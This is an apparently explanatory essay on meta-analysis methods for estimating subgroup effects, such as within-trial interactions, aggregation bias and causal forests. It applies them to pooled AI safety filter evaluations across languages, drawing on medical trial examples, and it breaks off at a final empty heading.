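*Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis* (Siegel, Koopmeiners and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as confounding between trials. Random assignment makes the two arms of a trial alike, but nobody assigns patient groups to trials at random. To illustrate this, Siegel and colleagues simulated five trials of a COVID-19 treatment, each with 100,000 patients. The treatment worked equally well in patients with and without antibodies to the virus, but it worked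 less well overall in the trials where more patients had antibodies. A model that combined the patients from all five trials wrongly found that those without antibodies benefited more.

AI evaluations probably have the same confounding, because a tester who works in one language may also use local attacks, a local judge and whichever model version was current at the time.

Siegel and colleagues identify another source of bias. Trials can differ in the proportion of patients they put in the treatment arm, and if that proportion is related to how strongly a characteristic predicts the outcome, a combined model can produce a false interaction. Testers can avoid this bias by running every prompt equally often in both arms.

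Comparing groups within an evaluation removes only the differences that affect both groups equally. If the judge reads group L's language poorly, the error remains in the interaction, and pooling many evaluations with similar judges will not remove it.

#### A weighted average of two comparisons

Pooling each group separately mixes within-evaluation and between-evaluation comparisons. Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *One-stage individual participant data meta-analysis models*, describe the result as a weighted average of the two. In the example, the within-evaluation estimate of +12 gets 36% of the weight and the between-evaluation estimate of −6.75 gets 64%:

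0.36 × 12 + 0.64 × (−6.75) = 0

The between-evaluation comparison gets more weight because evaluation C is large and has a very different mix of users. The pooled estimate is so precise because it uses this comparison in addition to the within-evaluation data. But the added comparison measures how results differ between evaluations, rather than between user groups in the same evaluation.

### The COVID-19 corticosteroid trials

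The World Health Organization combined seven trials of corticosteroids, drugs that suppress inflammation, in critically ill COVID-19 patients. *Could Exogenous Insulin Ameliorate the Metabolic Dysfunction Induced by Glucocorticoids and COVID-19?* reports that, across all 1,703 patients, 33% of those assigned to corticosteroids died within 28 days, compared with 41% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.66.

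In *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in metaanalysis*, Panaro, Röver and Friede (2025) used these data to ask whether the benefit depended on a patient's need for invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for them through a tube. Pooling each group separately gave an odds ratio of 0.79 for ventilated patients and 0.41 for the rest. Dividing the first by the second, before rounding, gives about 1.96, and a ratio above 1 means that the drugs helped ventilated patients less. Comparing the groups within each trial gave a ratio of 3.86.

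Only the within-trial estimate is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 1.38 to 10.78. The interval from pooling the groups separately runs from about 0.8 to 4.6.

Much of the gap comes from three trials that supplied data on ventilated patients only. They contained 75.3% of all patients, so they dominated the pooled result for the ventilated group but contributed nothing to the within-trial comparison. Without them, the ratio from pooling each group separately rises to 2.95, while the within-trial ratio stays at about 3.9. The remaining gap arises because the share of ventilated patients varied among the other four trials, so the trials were weighted differently in the two groups.

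The two methods give much closer results when few trials are limited to one group. Panaro and colleagues also analysed 15 trials of another type of COVID-19 drug, interleukin-6 antagonists, and compared patients who were taking corticosteroids with those who were not. Trials limited to one of these groups supplied 4.1% of the patients. The ratio was 0.74 when they pooled each group separately and 0.69 when they compared the groups within each trial.

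#### Why the within-trial answer may also be wrong

The ratio of 3.86 comes from four trials with 421 patients in total. The largest trial, RECOVERY, also enrolled patients who were not ventilated, but the World Health Organization's analysis excluded them because it was hard to tell which of them had been critically ill when they joined.

In the RECOVERY trial, however, ventilated patients seem to have benefited more from the corticosteroid dexamethasone than patients receiving oxygen without ventilation. According to the review article *COVID-19 Advanced Care*, 29.3% of ventilated patients died with the drug and 41.4% without it, an odds ratio of 0.59. Among patients receiving oxygen without ventilation, the rates were 23.3% and 26.2%, an odds ratio of 0.86. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second gives about 0.69.

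This comparison was also made within a single trial, RECOVERY, which enrolled 6,425 patients. Its patients on oxygen were probably less ill than the critically ill patients in the smaller trials, so both results may be correct for different people. Chance could also explain the 3.86, because it comes from few patients. Either way, a doctor should not conclude from the smaller trials that corticosteroids generally work less well in ventilated patients.

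### Hidden and false interactions

Fisher and colleagues illustrate the three procedures with trials of a programme that sent stroke patients home early with extra support. They asked whether having a carer at home changed how much the programme shortened the hospital stay:

- **Relating overall effects to the group mix:** the programme saved less time in trials where more patients had a carer (P < 0.001).
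- **Pooling each group separately:** there was no clear difference between patients with and without a carer (P = 0.39).
- **Comparing within trials:** the programme shortened the stay by 6.6 more days for patients who had a carer (P = 0.077).

One cause of the disagreement was a large trial in Montreal in which every patient had a carer. The within-trial result is weak evidence that carers help, because chance could explain it and the trials differed from one another. But the significant result in the opposite direction seems to come from differences between trials.

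Aggregation bias can also create an apparent interaction. *Estimating interactions and subgroup-specific treatment effects in meta-analysis without aggregation bias* (Godolphin, White and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 11 trials of radiotherapy after lung cancer surgery. Pooling each group separately made the effect on survival seem to depend on how far the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes (p = 0.034). Comparisons within trials showed no sign of this trend (p = 0.58). Two trials that enrolled only patients with unaffected lymph nodes had reported large harms, and they probably produced the apparent trend. An AI developer who made the same mistake could withdraw a filter from users it protects.

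### How often researchers use each procedure

Fisher and colleagues reviewed 82 meta-analyses from 2011 to 2014 that had individual patient data and tested for an interaction. Only two clearly relied on within-trial comparisons. Nineteen mixed within-trial and between-trial comparisons, seven only described the groups' results, and 54 gave too little detail to tell which comparisons they used. None reported relying on between-trial comparisons alone.

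Practice seems to have improved only slowly. Siegel and colleagues cite a more recent review of 100 such meta-analyses, of which 15% reported separating the two kinds of comparison.

Fisher and colleagues found enough published data in six of the 82 meta-analyses to reanalyse 31 interactions. Pooling each group separately gave a statistically significant result for about five of them (16%), compared with about two (6%) for within-trial comparisons. If none of the 31 interactions were real, chance would still produce one or two significant results.

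The reanalysis does not show which of the extra significant results were false. Some may be real interactions that the within-trial method had too little data to detect. Pooling each group separately did not make the interaction estimates larger or smaller on average, but individual estimates differed from the within-trial ones by up to 20% in either direction.

In 43% of the reviews, the main chart showed only the pooled effect for each group, so readers will naturally make the mistake of comparing those totals. Fisher and colleagues recommend showing both groups' effects side by side for each trial, next to a chart of the interactions. An analyst of AI evaluations could do the same by publishing a table like the one for A, B and C above.

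### Using evaluations that tested only one group

Leaving out evaluation C means ignoring 1,600 of the 3,600 prompts in each arm. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that within-trial comparisons often lack the power to detect a real interaction, and that between-trial comparisons can add a good deal. They accept combined estimates in exploratory work if researchers report the within-trial, between-trial and combined results separately.

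Another drawback of the within-evaluation method is that it produces only the difference in effect between groups. An interaction of +12 could mean that the filter changes harmful answers by −20 points in group E and −8 in group L, or by −6 and +6. A developer deciding whether to use the filter for group L needs to know which is true.

#### Fixing the interaction first

To solve this, Godolphin and colleagues first estimate the interaction from within-trial comparisons. They then subtract it from every result for one group, so that all the results estimate the effect on the other group, and pool them. They add the interaction back to get the effect on the first group, and widen the intervals to allow for uncertainty in the interaction.

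In the example, subtracting the within-evaluation interaction of 12 points from the effects in group L turns −8, +6 and −16 into −20, −6 and −28. Pooling these with the two English results gives −19.7 points for group E, and adding 12 back gives −7.7 for group L. Both estimates use every prompt, and they differ by exactly the within-evaluation interaction.

The method assumes that evaluation C could in principle have tested group E, and would then have found the same interaction as A and B. Godolphin and colleagues call this assumption transitivity. Because evaluation C did not test group E, the method fills in a value of −28, and the estimate of −19.7 depends heavily on it. The filter reduced harmful answers to English prompts by 20 points in A and 6 in B, so an estimate this close to the larger figure seems too favourable.

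Godolphin and colleagues advise analysts to examine the design and setting of any single-group trial that carries a lot of weight, and they say the corticosteroid data need this check. Panaro and colleagues found that this method and several others gave odds ratios of 0.25 to 0.28 for patients without ventilation in those data, a benefit they considered implausibly strong.

#### Using the same weights throughout

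Panaro and colleagues trace the disagreement between the methods to unequal weights. If every evaluation has the same weight, w_j, in both groups and in the interaction, then

Σ w_j d_Lj − Σ w_j d_Ej = Σ w_j (d_Lj − d_Ej)

The difference between the two pooled effects must then equal the pooled interaction, and the aggregation bias in the earlier formula is zero. They call this principle Same Weighting Across Different Analyses (SWADA).

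An analyst still has to choose the weights. Panaro and colleagues consider several options, including equal weights, weights based on the size of each trial's smaller group, and the weights that make the interaction estimate most precise. The last option gives evaluations A and B half the weight each and evaluation C none, so the estimates are −13 points for group E and −1 for group L.

| Method | Group E | Group L | L minus E |
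|---|---|---|---|
| Pool each group separately | −13.0 | −13.0 | 0 |
| Fix the interaction first (Godolphin and colleagues) | −19.7 | −7.7 | +12 |
| Same weights, A and B only (Panaro and colleagues) | −13.0 | −1.0 | +12 |

The last two methods give matching estimates of the interaction but different estimates of how well the filter protects group L. The same-weights estimate averages only evaluations A and B, so it leaves out C's good evidence that the filter can protect group L. The other estimate includes that evidence but relies on an assumption about what C would have found in English. An analyst could reasonably report the same-weights estimates and show C's result next to them. If C's attacks and model are closest to what real users experience, its −16 may be the most relevant figure for group L.

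In simulations by Panaro and colleagues, where the treatment effect varied with the mix of patients, pooling each group separately gave 95% intervals that contained the true interaction far less than 95% of the time. Intervals from the other methods contained it about 95% of the time. But the same-weights method can lose a lot of data, and Panaro and colleagues describe it as a general principle "rather than as a universally preferable estimator".

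Panaro, Röver and Friede (2025) have also built a Bayesian model that gives matching group effects and interactions, described in *Consistent Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis on subgroup specific effects and interactions*. The model adjusts for how much information each group contributes to each trial. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a stated prior assumption, here about how much trials are likely to differ. This is useful when there are only a few trials, as will often be the case with AI evaluations, because a few trials provide little information about the variation between them.

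#### Evaluations with no results by group

Some testers report only an overall effect and the share of prompts from each group. Wheaton, Gsteiger and colleagues (2025), in *Combining treatment effects from mixed populations in meta-analysis*, review methods for including such results. Several of them rely on the share-weighted average, which for two groups can be written as

overall effect = effect in group E + p × interaction

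where p is group L's share of the prompts. Suppose evaluation D found an overall effect of −10 points with 30% of its prompts from group L. If the interaction is +12, the effect is −10 − 0.3 × 12 = −13.6 points in group E and −1.6 in group L.

This calculation also assumes that the interaction from A and B applies to D. It works for differences in rates, but odds ratios do not average in this way. Wheaton and colleagues warn that using them can bias the result when the groups respond very differently.

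Evaluations with mixed groups can bias the combined result even when they are given less weight. Wheaton and colleagues describe a simulation study in which this happened in several scenarios, and the researchers who ran it did not recommend down-weighting them. A lower weight reduces the influence of the wrong group but doesn't remove it.

### Separating the comparisons when records are available

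An analyst who has the individual records from every evaluation can fit one statistical model to all of them, called a one-stage analysis. A two-stage analysis produces an estimate for each evaluation and then pools the estimates. Burke, Ensor and Riley (2016), in *Meta-analysis using individual participant data*, conclude that when the two approaches disagree, the cause is usually their different assumptions, not the number of stages.

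Having records does not prevent aggregation bias. Let x_ij be 1 if prompt i in evaluation j comes from group L and 0 if it comes from group E. A simple model of the filter's effect on that prompt is

effect = α + β x_ij

This combines within-evaluation and between-evaluation comparisons, and in the example it gives an interaction of zero, just as pooling each group separately does.

Hua and colleagues recommend centring the characteristic, which means subtracting its average in each trial. In the example that average is p_j, group L's share of the prompts:

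effect = α + β_A p_j + β_W (x_ij − p_j)

The coefficient β_W now measures only the within-evaluation interaction, and β_A measures how the overall effect changes with the mix of groups. In evaluations A and B, the centred value x_ij − p_j is −0.2 for English prompts and +0.8 for prompts from group L. In evaluation C, it is zero for every prompt, so C cannot affect β_W. The model gives β_W = +12 and β_A = −6.75, which match the two separate calculations above.

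Another solution is to replace α + β_A p_j with a separate effect for each evaluation. This also gives +12, without assuming that the overall effect changes linearly with the group mix. A model of the harmful answers themselves, rather than the difference between arms, also needs a separate starting rate for each evaluation and, where the data allow, a separate gap between the groups when the filter is off. More flexible models can use several characteristics at once, but they need the same separation.

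Hua and colleagues tested whether the treatment effect changed with age in five trials that compared epilepsy drugs. Without centring, the interaction was −0.011 per year of age on the log hazard scale, a measure of how quickly events occur (95% interval −0.019 to −0.003, p = 0.004). With centring, it was −0.007 (−0.019 to 0.005, p = 0.22).

The result lost statistical significance partly because the estimate moved towards zero and partly because the interval became wider. The interval grew by 50% because the centred model uses less information. The epilepsy data are still compatible with a real effect of age, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the first analysis suggested.

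#### Checking whether the separation matters

Comparing β_W with β_A directly tests for aggregation bias, but the test may miss a serious bias because β_A is usually very imprecise. Its precision depends on the number of evaluations, not the number of prompts.

Siegel and colleagues propose fitting the model twice, once with a single treatment effect for all the trials and once with a separate effect for each. If the interaction estimates from the two fits are so close that the difference would not matter to a doctor, they use the simpler model, which makes it easier to estimate the effect in each group. Otherwise, they look for the cause of the difference.

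They tried this on real trials of antibody treatments for COVID-19. The interaction, expressed as a ratio of recovery rates, was 1.18 with a single treatment effect and 1.19 with separate effects, so confounding between trials probably did not produce it. In the A, B and C example, the two models would give 0 and +12, so the analyst would know that something was wrong.

If analysts decide what counts as "similar" for this check after seeing the results, they could choose the answer they prefer. They can avoid this by setting a limit beforehand, such as three percentage points. The simpler model may also have little benefit. In the antibody trials, both models gave the same 95% interval, from 1.01 to 1.39.

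Siegel and colleagues also suggest drawing a funnel plot for each group, which charts each trial's effect against its precision. The plot will be lopsided if the trials with the most patients from that group have consistently higher or lower effects than the others, and this may be a sign of confounding. With three or four evaluations, though, almost any plot can look lopsided by chance.

### Getting more within-evaluation comparisons

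Medical researchers usually have to use existing trials because they cannot go back and recruit another kind of patient, but an AI tester who still has access to the same model, filter and judge can add another group at any time.

In the example, tester C could run 1,600 comparable English prompts in each arm. Evaluation C would then provide its own estimate of the interaction, with a standard error of 2.3 points, and the interval for the pooled interaction would narrow from ±7.1 to ±3.8. That interval is narrower than the ±4.3 from pooling each group separately, and it doesn't depend on comparing different evaluations. If tester C found an interaction far from +12, the analyst would learn that A and B are a poor guide to other settings.

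Testers can prevent most of the problem by agreeing in advance on the mix of groups. Panaro and colleagues show that if each group's share is the same in every trial, the two methods of pooling should agree, at least when the groups' variances depend only on their sizes and the true effects do not vary between trials. The groups need not be the same size, but equal sizes give the most precise estimate of the interaction. With 1,000 prompts per arm, an even split gives a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 5.1 for a split of 800 to 200.

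Some characteristics don't vary within an evaluation. *Introduction to Trial-Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) distinguishes characteristics of a trial from those of its participants. If each AI tester used a different base model, an analyst can only learn whether the filter's effect depends on the model by comparing evaluations, and other differences between the evaluations can confound that comparison. If a tester runs the same prompts on two models, the analyst can compare the filter's effect on each model within that evaluation.

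## Combining record-level data to estimate effects for finer groups

Published tables limit an analyst to the groups that each tester chose to report, usually one characteristic at a time. Suppose an evaluation reports a filter's effect by language and by the amount of detail in the prompt, with equal numbers of prompts in each combination. The rate of harmful answers changes by −10 points in English and −6 in language L, and by −10 points for detailed prompts and −6 for brief ones. Very different patterns fit these figures:

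| | English, detailed | English, brief | Language L, detailed | Language L, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | −12 | −8 | −8 | −4 |
| Pattern 2 | −4 | −16 | −16 | +4 |

In pattern 2, the filter harms people who write brief prompts in language L, but neither table of results shows this. An analyst with the individual records can calculate all four effects directly. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Methods for Integrating Trials and Non-Experimental Data to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* that medical papers rarely report every subgroup an analyst needs, because subgroups often combine several characteristics.

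With record-level data, analysts can also search for groups that nobody defined in advance. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed an experiment in which researchers mailed Michigan voters the voting records of their household and neighbours. The mailing raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average, and the original researchers, using simple linear models, had found no evidence that the effect varied. The reanalysis found signs that the mailing lowered turnout among a small number of people who had voted in only one of the five previous elections.

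That experiment had about 229,000 participants, and few safety evaluations are nearly that large. The review by Brantner and colleagues cites a rule of thumb that testing an interaction takes four times as many people as testing an average effect. With two equal groups, each group's effect estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the overall variance. With 16 equal groups and 1,600 prompts per arm, each group has 100 prompts per arm. If about 30% of answers are harmful, the standard error of each group's effect is about 6.5 percentage points. Most of the methods below are meant to reduce this error by using information from similar prompts or from other evaluations.

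### One effect function or several

An effect function gives the conditional effect for any combination of characteristics x. The analyst may assume one function, Δ(x), for all the evaluations, or allow each evaluation s its own function, Δ_s(x). (Most papers write τ instead of Δ.)

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Study R-Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Across Studies*, connect the two with a weighted average:

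Δ(x) = Σ p(s | x) Δ_s(x)

Here p(s | x) is the probability that a record with characteristics x came from evaluation s. These weights can bring back aggregation bias. In the earlier example of evaluations A, B and C, they equal the weights for pooling each group separately, so the overall function is again −13 points for both groups and hides the 12-point interaction. The overall function correctly describes the collected records, but an analyst who wants to compare groups needs the separate functions.

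### Three learners for a single evaluation

When each user is in only one arm, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened in the other. A learner is a procedure for doing this with an ordinary prediction method, often a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the records by characteristics, such as whether they are in English, and predicts the average outcome in each final group, called a leaf.

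**The S-learner** uses a single model:

1. Fit a model that predicts whether a response is harmful from the characteristics and the arm.
2. For each record, predict the outcome with the arm set to "with the intervention" and again with it set to "without".
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first.

The model treats the arm like any other characteristic, so a forest may hardly use it. Künzel and colleagues found that this helps when the true effect is mostly zero but can otherwise bias the estimates towards zero. That bias is a concern for an analyst looking for harm because it could hide a harmful effect.

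**The X-learner** fills in the missing outcomes:

1. Fit a separate model of the outcome in each arm.
2. For each record with the intervention, subtract the predicted outcome without it from the observed outcome. For each record without the intervention, subtract the observed outcome from the predicted outcome with it.
3. In each arm, fit a model that predicts these estimated effects from the characteristics. Call the results Δ₁(x) for the arm with the intervention and Δ₀(x) for the arm without it.
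4. Combine them as g(x)Δ₀(x) + (1 − g(x))Δ₁(x), where g(x) is usually the share of records with characteristics x that received the intervention.

The X-learner is most useful when one arm is much larger than the other. If a developer switches a filter off for 1% of users, g(x) is 0.99, so nearly all the weight goes to Δ₀(x). That estimate compares the few unfiltered outcomes with predictions from a model fitted to the many filtered ones.

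**The causal forest** also averages many trees, but each tree splits the data so that the intervention's effect differs between branches. The effect in a leaf is the difference between the two arms' average outcomes there.

A tree that uses the same records to place its splits and measure effects will exaggerate the differences between leaves. Fukui's study had the same problem when it sorted 16 languages into two sets by their measured effects and then compared the sets. Wager and Athey's *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) therefore requires "honest" trees, which use each record's outcome either to place the splits or to measure the effects, but not both.

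### A shortcut for paired prompts

Künzel and colleagues remark that if researchers could observe each person's own effect, they could simply regress it on the person's characteristics. Medical researchers can't, but a tester who runs every prompt in both arms comes close. The difference for prompt i is

d_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

which is −1 if the response became safe, +1 if it became harmful and 0 if the label stayed the same. Any ordinary regression or forest that predicts d_i from the characteristics then estimates the conditional effect, and there are no missing outcomes to fill in.

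The same approach works for several evaluations if each has its own level, α_s:

d_i = α_s + f(x_i) + noise

The function f(x) then measures how the effect varies between prompts within an evaluation, which avoids aggregation bias. The model assumes that f(x) is the same in every evaluation. The analyst can check this by letting f(x) differ between evaluations that tested the same groups.

Pairing makes estimates more precise, which is useful in small groups. At the rates in Afrasyab's test of a medical safety instruction, an estimate from 100 pairs would have a standard error of about 5.2 points, compared with 6.6 for 100 separate prompts in each arm.

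The analyst needs to keep all versions of a question together when splitting the records into a set for fitting the model and a set for testing it. If a prompt is in one set and its translation is in the other, the model will look more accurate than it is.

Trials with real users and long conversations still need the learners above, because pairing fails there.

### Five ways to join the evaluations

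| Method | Procedure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | Merge all the records and ignore where they came from | Every evaluation has the same effect function |
| Pooling with a label | Merge the records and include the evaluation as another characteristic | The learner can detect which evaluations differ |
| Ensemble | Fit a model in each evaluation, apply every model to every record, then fit a final model to all the predictions | The evaluations' models have something useful to add to one another |
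| Mixed-effects model | Fit one regression in which the starting level, effect and interactions vary between evaluations around common averages | The analyst has specified the right interactions |
| No pooling | Analyse each evaluation separately | Each evaluation has enough data of its own |

In an ensemble of 10 evaluations with 500 records each, the 10 local models each estimate an effect for all 5,000 records. The final model is trained on these 50,000 estimates. It predicts each one from the record's characteristics and a label for the local model that produced it.

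#### The main comparison

Brantner and colleagues compared these methods in 2023 on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. Most of their datasets contained 10 trials of 500 people, with half of each trial receiving the treatment. Each person had five characteristics, and the treatment effect depended on one of them in the simpler of the two main scenarios and on two in the other. The effect also shifted by a different amount in each trial, and in some settings the influence of the main characteristic varied between trials too. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each setting and compared 19 combinations of methods by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between a person's true and estimated effects.

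Complete pooling did worst, and its error grew much faster than the other methods' as the trials diverged. An analyst who merges records from several testers should therefore keep a label on each record showing which evaluation it came from.

The causal forest with a trial label and the ensemble that used a random forest as its final model were accurate in nearly every setting, including when the trials had different sizes or different mixes of people. The mixed-effects model did well when the true effect was close to the straight-line pattern it assumed, and poorly otherwise. It is still useful for testing a few named groups because, unlike the forests, it gives a standard significance test for each interaction.

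The causal forest with a trial label did much worse with 30 trials. Brantner and colleagues traced the problem to the forest's splits. Their measure of how much the forest used the labels of the most unusual fifth of trials fell from 0.090 with 10 trials to 0.034 with 20 and less than 0.001 with 30. With 30 trials, the forest missed real differences between trials and split more often on characteristics that had no influence on the effect.

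They consider 30 trials unlikely in medicine, but AI evaluations could easily reach that number if each combination of tester and base model counts as a separate trial. The ensemble forest did not have this problem. With paired prompts, giving each evaluation its own α_s also avoids it, because the forest no longer has to learn which evaluations differ.

Fitting a separate model to each trial, with no pooling, was about as accurate as the best combined methods. But the comparison measured accuracy only for people inside the trials, and separate models provide no way to choose one for anyone else. The simulated outcomes also had very little random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the effects varied by several times as much. A yes-or-no safety score with a 30% rate of harm has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the filter's effect may vary between groups by only 0.1 or 0.2,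 so small evaluations of that kind would probably gain more from combining their data.

Honest causal forests had slightly larger errors than ordinary ones in these simulations. An analyst searching for harmed groups should probably still use an honest forest, because an ordinary one is more likely to exaggerate a chance difference.

#### Four depression trials

Brantner and colleagues then applied the methods to four real trials that compared two antidepressants, duloxetine and vortioxetine, in 1,847 patients. A standard regression found a clear average difference, with symptom scores falling 2.49 points more on duloxetine (standard error 0.49). But when a causal forest with a trial label estimated the difference for each patient, every patient's 95% interval included zero.

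These results are compatible because an average uses every patient, while an individual estimate relies mainly on the few patients similar to that person. A safety evaluation of the same size could likewise show that a filter works on average without identifying any kind of prompt for which it clearly works or fails. The analyst should then report effects for broader groups, and shouldn't conclude that the filter does harm on the prompts with unfavourable estimates.

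Age was the only characteristic that seemed to matter, with duloxetine's advantage growing by 0.09 points per year of age (p = 0.03). But the analysis included 12 characteristics, and if none mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 31% of the time. In a separate regression, the interval for age just included zero. Brantner and colleagues call for further study of this pattern, which in medicine may require another trial. An AI tester can often test a suspected group within days by writing new prompts for it.

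The choice of learner also affected the average estimate. With a trial label, the S-learner's estimates averaged 0.91 points, while those of the X-learner and causal forest averaged 2.52 and 2.37, probably because the S-learner is biased towards zero. A similar error in a safety evaluation could make a filter's harm look close to zero.

#### Predicting the effect in a new setting

In a follow-up, *Precision Mental Health*, Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fit a model in each trial and then use a random-effects meta-analysis to combine the estimates for each type of patient. This produces a prediction interval, a range that should contain the effect for that type of patient in a new setting. The interval accounts for both differences between trials and chance.

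This method needs more than a few evaluations. For language L, evaluations A, B and C found effects of −8, +6 and −16 points. With three results this different, the usual formula gives a 95% prediction interval for a fourth tester's result of about −171 to +158 points, which is wider than the range of possible effects.

### The multi-study R-learner

Nie and Wager (2019), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, developed the R-learner to separate how risky a record is from how much the treatment changes the risk. Let m(x) be the average outcome for records with characteristics x across both arms, and let e(x) be the share of them in the arm with the intervention. A is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. Then

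Y − m(x) = (A − e(x)) Δ(x) + noise

Suppose a filter lowers the rate of harmful answers in a group from 30% to 20%, and half the records are in each arm. The average rate is 25%, so the filtered records' rate is 5 points below average and the unfiltered records' rate is 5 points above, each half of the 10-point effect. The R-learner first estimates the average rate, m(x), and the probability that a record is filtered, e(x), then chooses the effect function that best fits these gaps.

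Allowing for e(x) matters when some groups are more likely than others to receive the intervention. Nie and Wager describe a study of phone calls encouraging people to vote, in which the chance of being called varied. A simple comparison suggested that a call raised turnout by 4 percentage points, but a proper analysis showed that any effect was smaller than 1 point.

Shyr and colleagues extend the method to several studies by minimising

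Σ_i [ Y_i − m(x_i) − Σ_s (A_i − e_s(x_i)) p(s | x_i) Δ_s(x_i) ]²

plus a penalty for overly complicated effect functions. The analyst estimates m and e_s within each study, estimates p(s | x) from all the records, and then fits all the effect functions together. The method assumes that treatment is as good as random within each study once the analyst accounts for the recorded characteristics. It also requires every study to record the same characteristics and to share its individual records.

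In simulations with four studies and 40 characteristics, this method was generally more accurate than fitting a separate R-learner in each study and averaging the results. Shyr and colleagues also prove that it is more precise under certain conditions, but the proof covers only the case of two studies with different splits between treatment and control.

Most AI evaluations put half of their records in each arm. Every e_s is then 1/2, and the inner sum becomes (A_i − 1/2) Δ(x_i), where Δ is the overall function from earlier. The fit can then distinguish one evaluation's effects from another's only through the penalty and any limits the analyst places on the shape of the functions. The method therefore mainly estimates the overall function, which showed no difference between English and language L in the example. It seems better suited to live trials with different splits, such as one company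 that filters half its traffic and another that filters 90%.

### Using outside data without adding bias

A developer may trust one randomised trial of a filter but find it too small to study individual groups. Other testers' data could help, though their users, judge or model version may be different. Karlsson, De Bartolomeis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials Leveraging External Data*, propose the QR-learner for this situation:

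1. Use both datasets to fit two models, h₁(x) and h₀(x), that predict the outcome with and without the intervention. Outside records that resemble those in the trial get more weight.
2. For each record in the trial, use these predictions to calculate a substitute for its unknown effect.
3. Regress these substitutes on the characteristics, using only the trial's records.

When the trial has equal arms, the substitute is 2Y − h₁(x) − h₀(x) for a record with the intervention and h₁(x) + h₀(x) − 2Y for a record without it. Averaging over the two arms cancels the predictions h₁ and h₀ and leaves the true effect, so poor outside data can make the estimates noisier but cannot bias them. This holds only if assignment is random with known probabilities, the analyst fits h₁ and h₀ on different records from those used in the later steps, and the final regression is flexible enough to represent the true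 effect function.

Karlsson and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials of 250 people. The table gives the typical error in the estimated effects (the root mean squared error). "Matching" means that people with the same recorded characteristics had the same expected outcomes in both datasets and that the outside data had no hidden bias.

| Method | 1,000 matching outside records | 1,000 mismatched | 10,000 matching | 10,000 mismatched |
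|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the average effect for everyone | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Same approach with trial data only | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| QR-learner | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Merge the data and model each arm | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Estimating individual effects from trial data alone was hardly better than using the average for everyone. The QR-learner did better, even when the outside data did not match the trial data. The simulation favoured it somewhat, because the true effect and the final regression were both straight-line functions of the characteristics. In a separate test, the QR-learner raised the chance of detecting a real interaction by 10 to 20 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

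In real data from a Tennessee experiment on class sizes, adding 1,000 records from rural schools did not improve the QR-learner's estimates for urban schools over using the urban data alone, but adding urban records did improve its estimates for rural schools. Karlsson and colleagues also offer a weighted average of the QR-learner and the trial-only method, which should be at least as accurate as the better of the two in large samples. Adding more outside data eventually stops helping, because the final regression uses only trial data.

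The QR-learner adds nothing when prompts are paired, because the average of a prompt's two substitutes is exactly d_i, whatever the outside models predict. A tester who can pair prompts should do so, and use the QR-learner only for trials in which each user is in just one arm.

Outside data may also come from ordinary use, such as logs from before and after a filter's launch. Cheng and Cai (2021), in *Adaptive Combination of Conditional Average Treatment Effects*, combine a trial's estimate with an outside one:

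combined estimate = trial estimate + η × (outside estimate − trial estimate)

The weight η shrinks as the gap between the two estimates grows, and it can fall to zero. This should work well for large groups. In a small group, where an analyst most wants to use the logs, the trial's estimate may be too noisy to show that the logs are biased.

### When developers cannot share their prompts

All the methods so far need records from several evaluations in one place, but not the text of the prompts. A developer could remove the text and share each record's arm, the judge's label and characteristics such as language and topic. If even that is too sensitive, the developers can agree on one regression, each run it on their own data and share only the coefficients and standard errors. Analysts can pool interactions this way if every study used the same model, according to the review by Brantner and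 colleagues. This works for groups the developers named in advance.

*A Tree-based Model Averaging Approach for Personalized Treatment Effect Estimation* (Tan, Chang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a more flexible method for hospitals that cannot share patient records. The ensemble that Brantner and colleagues tested is adapted from it. Each of the other hospitals fits its own effect model and sends it to the target hospital, which wants better estimates. The target hospital fits a model to half its own records, applies all the models to the other half, and trains a forest on the predictions. If the forest separates another hospital's predictions from the target hospital's, the other hospital's model gets little or no weight.

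The weights can differ between patients. A treatment might have similar effects at two hospitals for women but not for men, so each hospital would use the other's model only for women. Similarly, a developer might use another company's results for English prompts but not for Yoruba ones.

In simulations with 20 sites of 500 people each, sharing models reduced the mean squared error to between 11% and 34% of the error from using the target site's data alone. With 100 people per site, the range was 54% to 69%, so sharing helped less when each site had little data. The local model was also a fairly weak baseline, because it was a single tree and averaging many trees usually improves on one.

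Tan and colleagues also applied the method to 7,022 patients receiving oxygen at 20 hospitals. They estimated that following its recommendations would raise survival by 3 percentage points compared with the treatment patients received. These patients had not been assigned to treatment at random, so the estimate depends on having recorded every important difference between patients who received different treatments. AI developers could avoid that problem by sharing models fitted to randomised or paired evaluations.

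Another option suits a developer who has their own records but only published results from everyone else. *Integrate Meta-analysis into Specific Study (InMASS) for Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effect* (2025) describes a method that combines individual records from one trial with summary results from others.

### What no learner can repair

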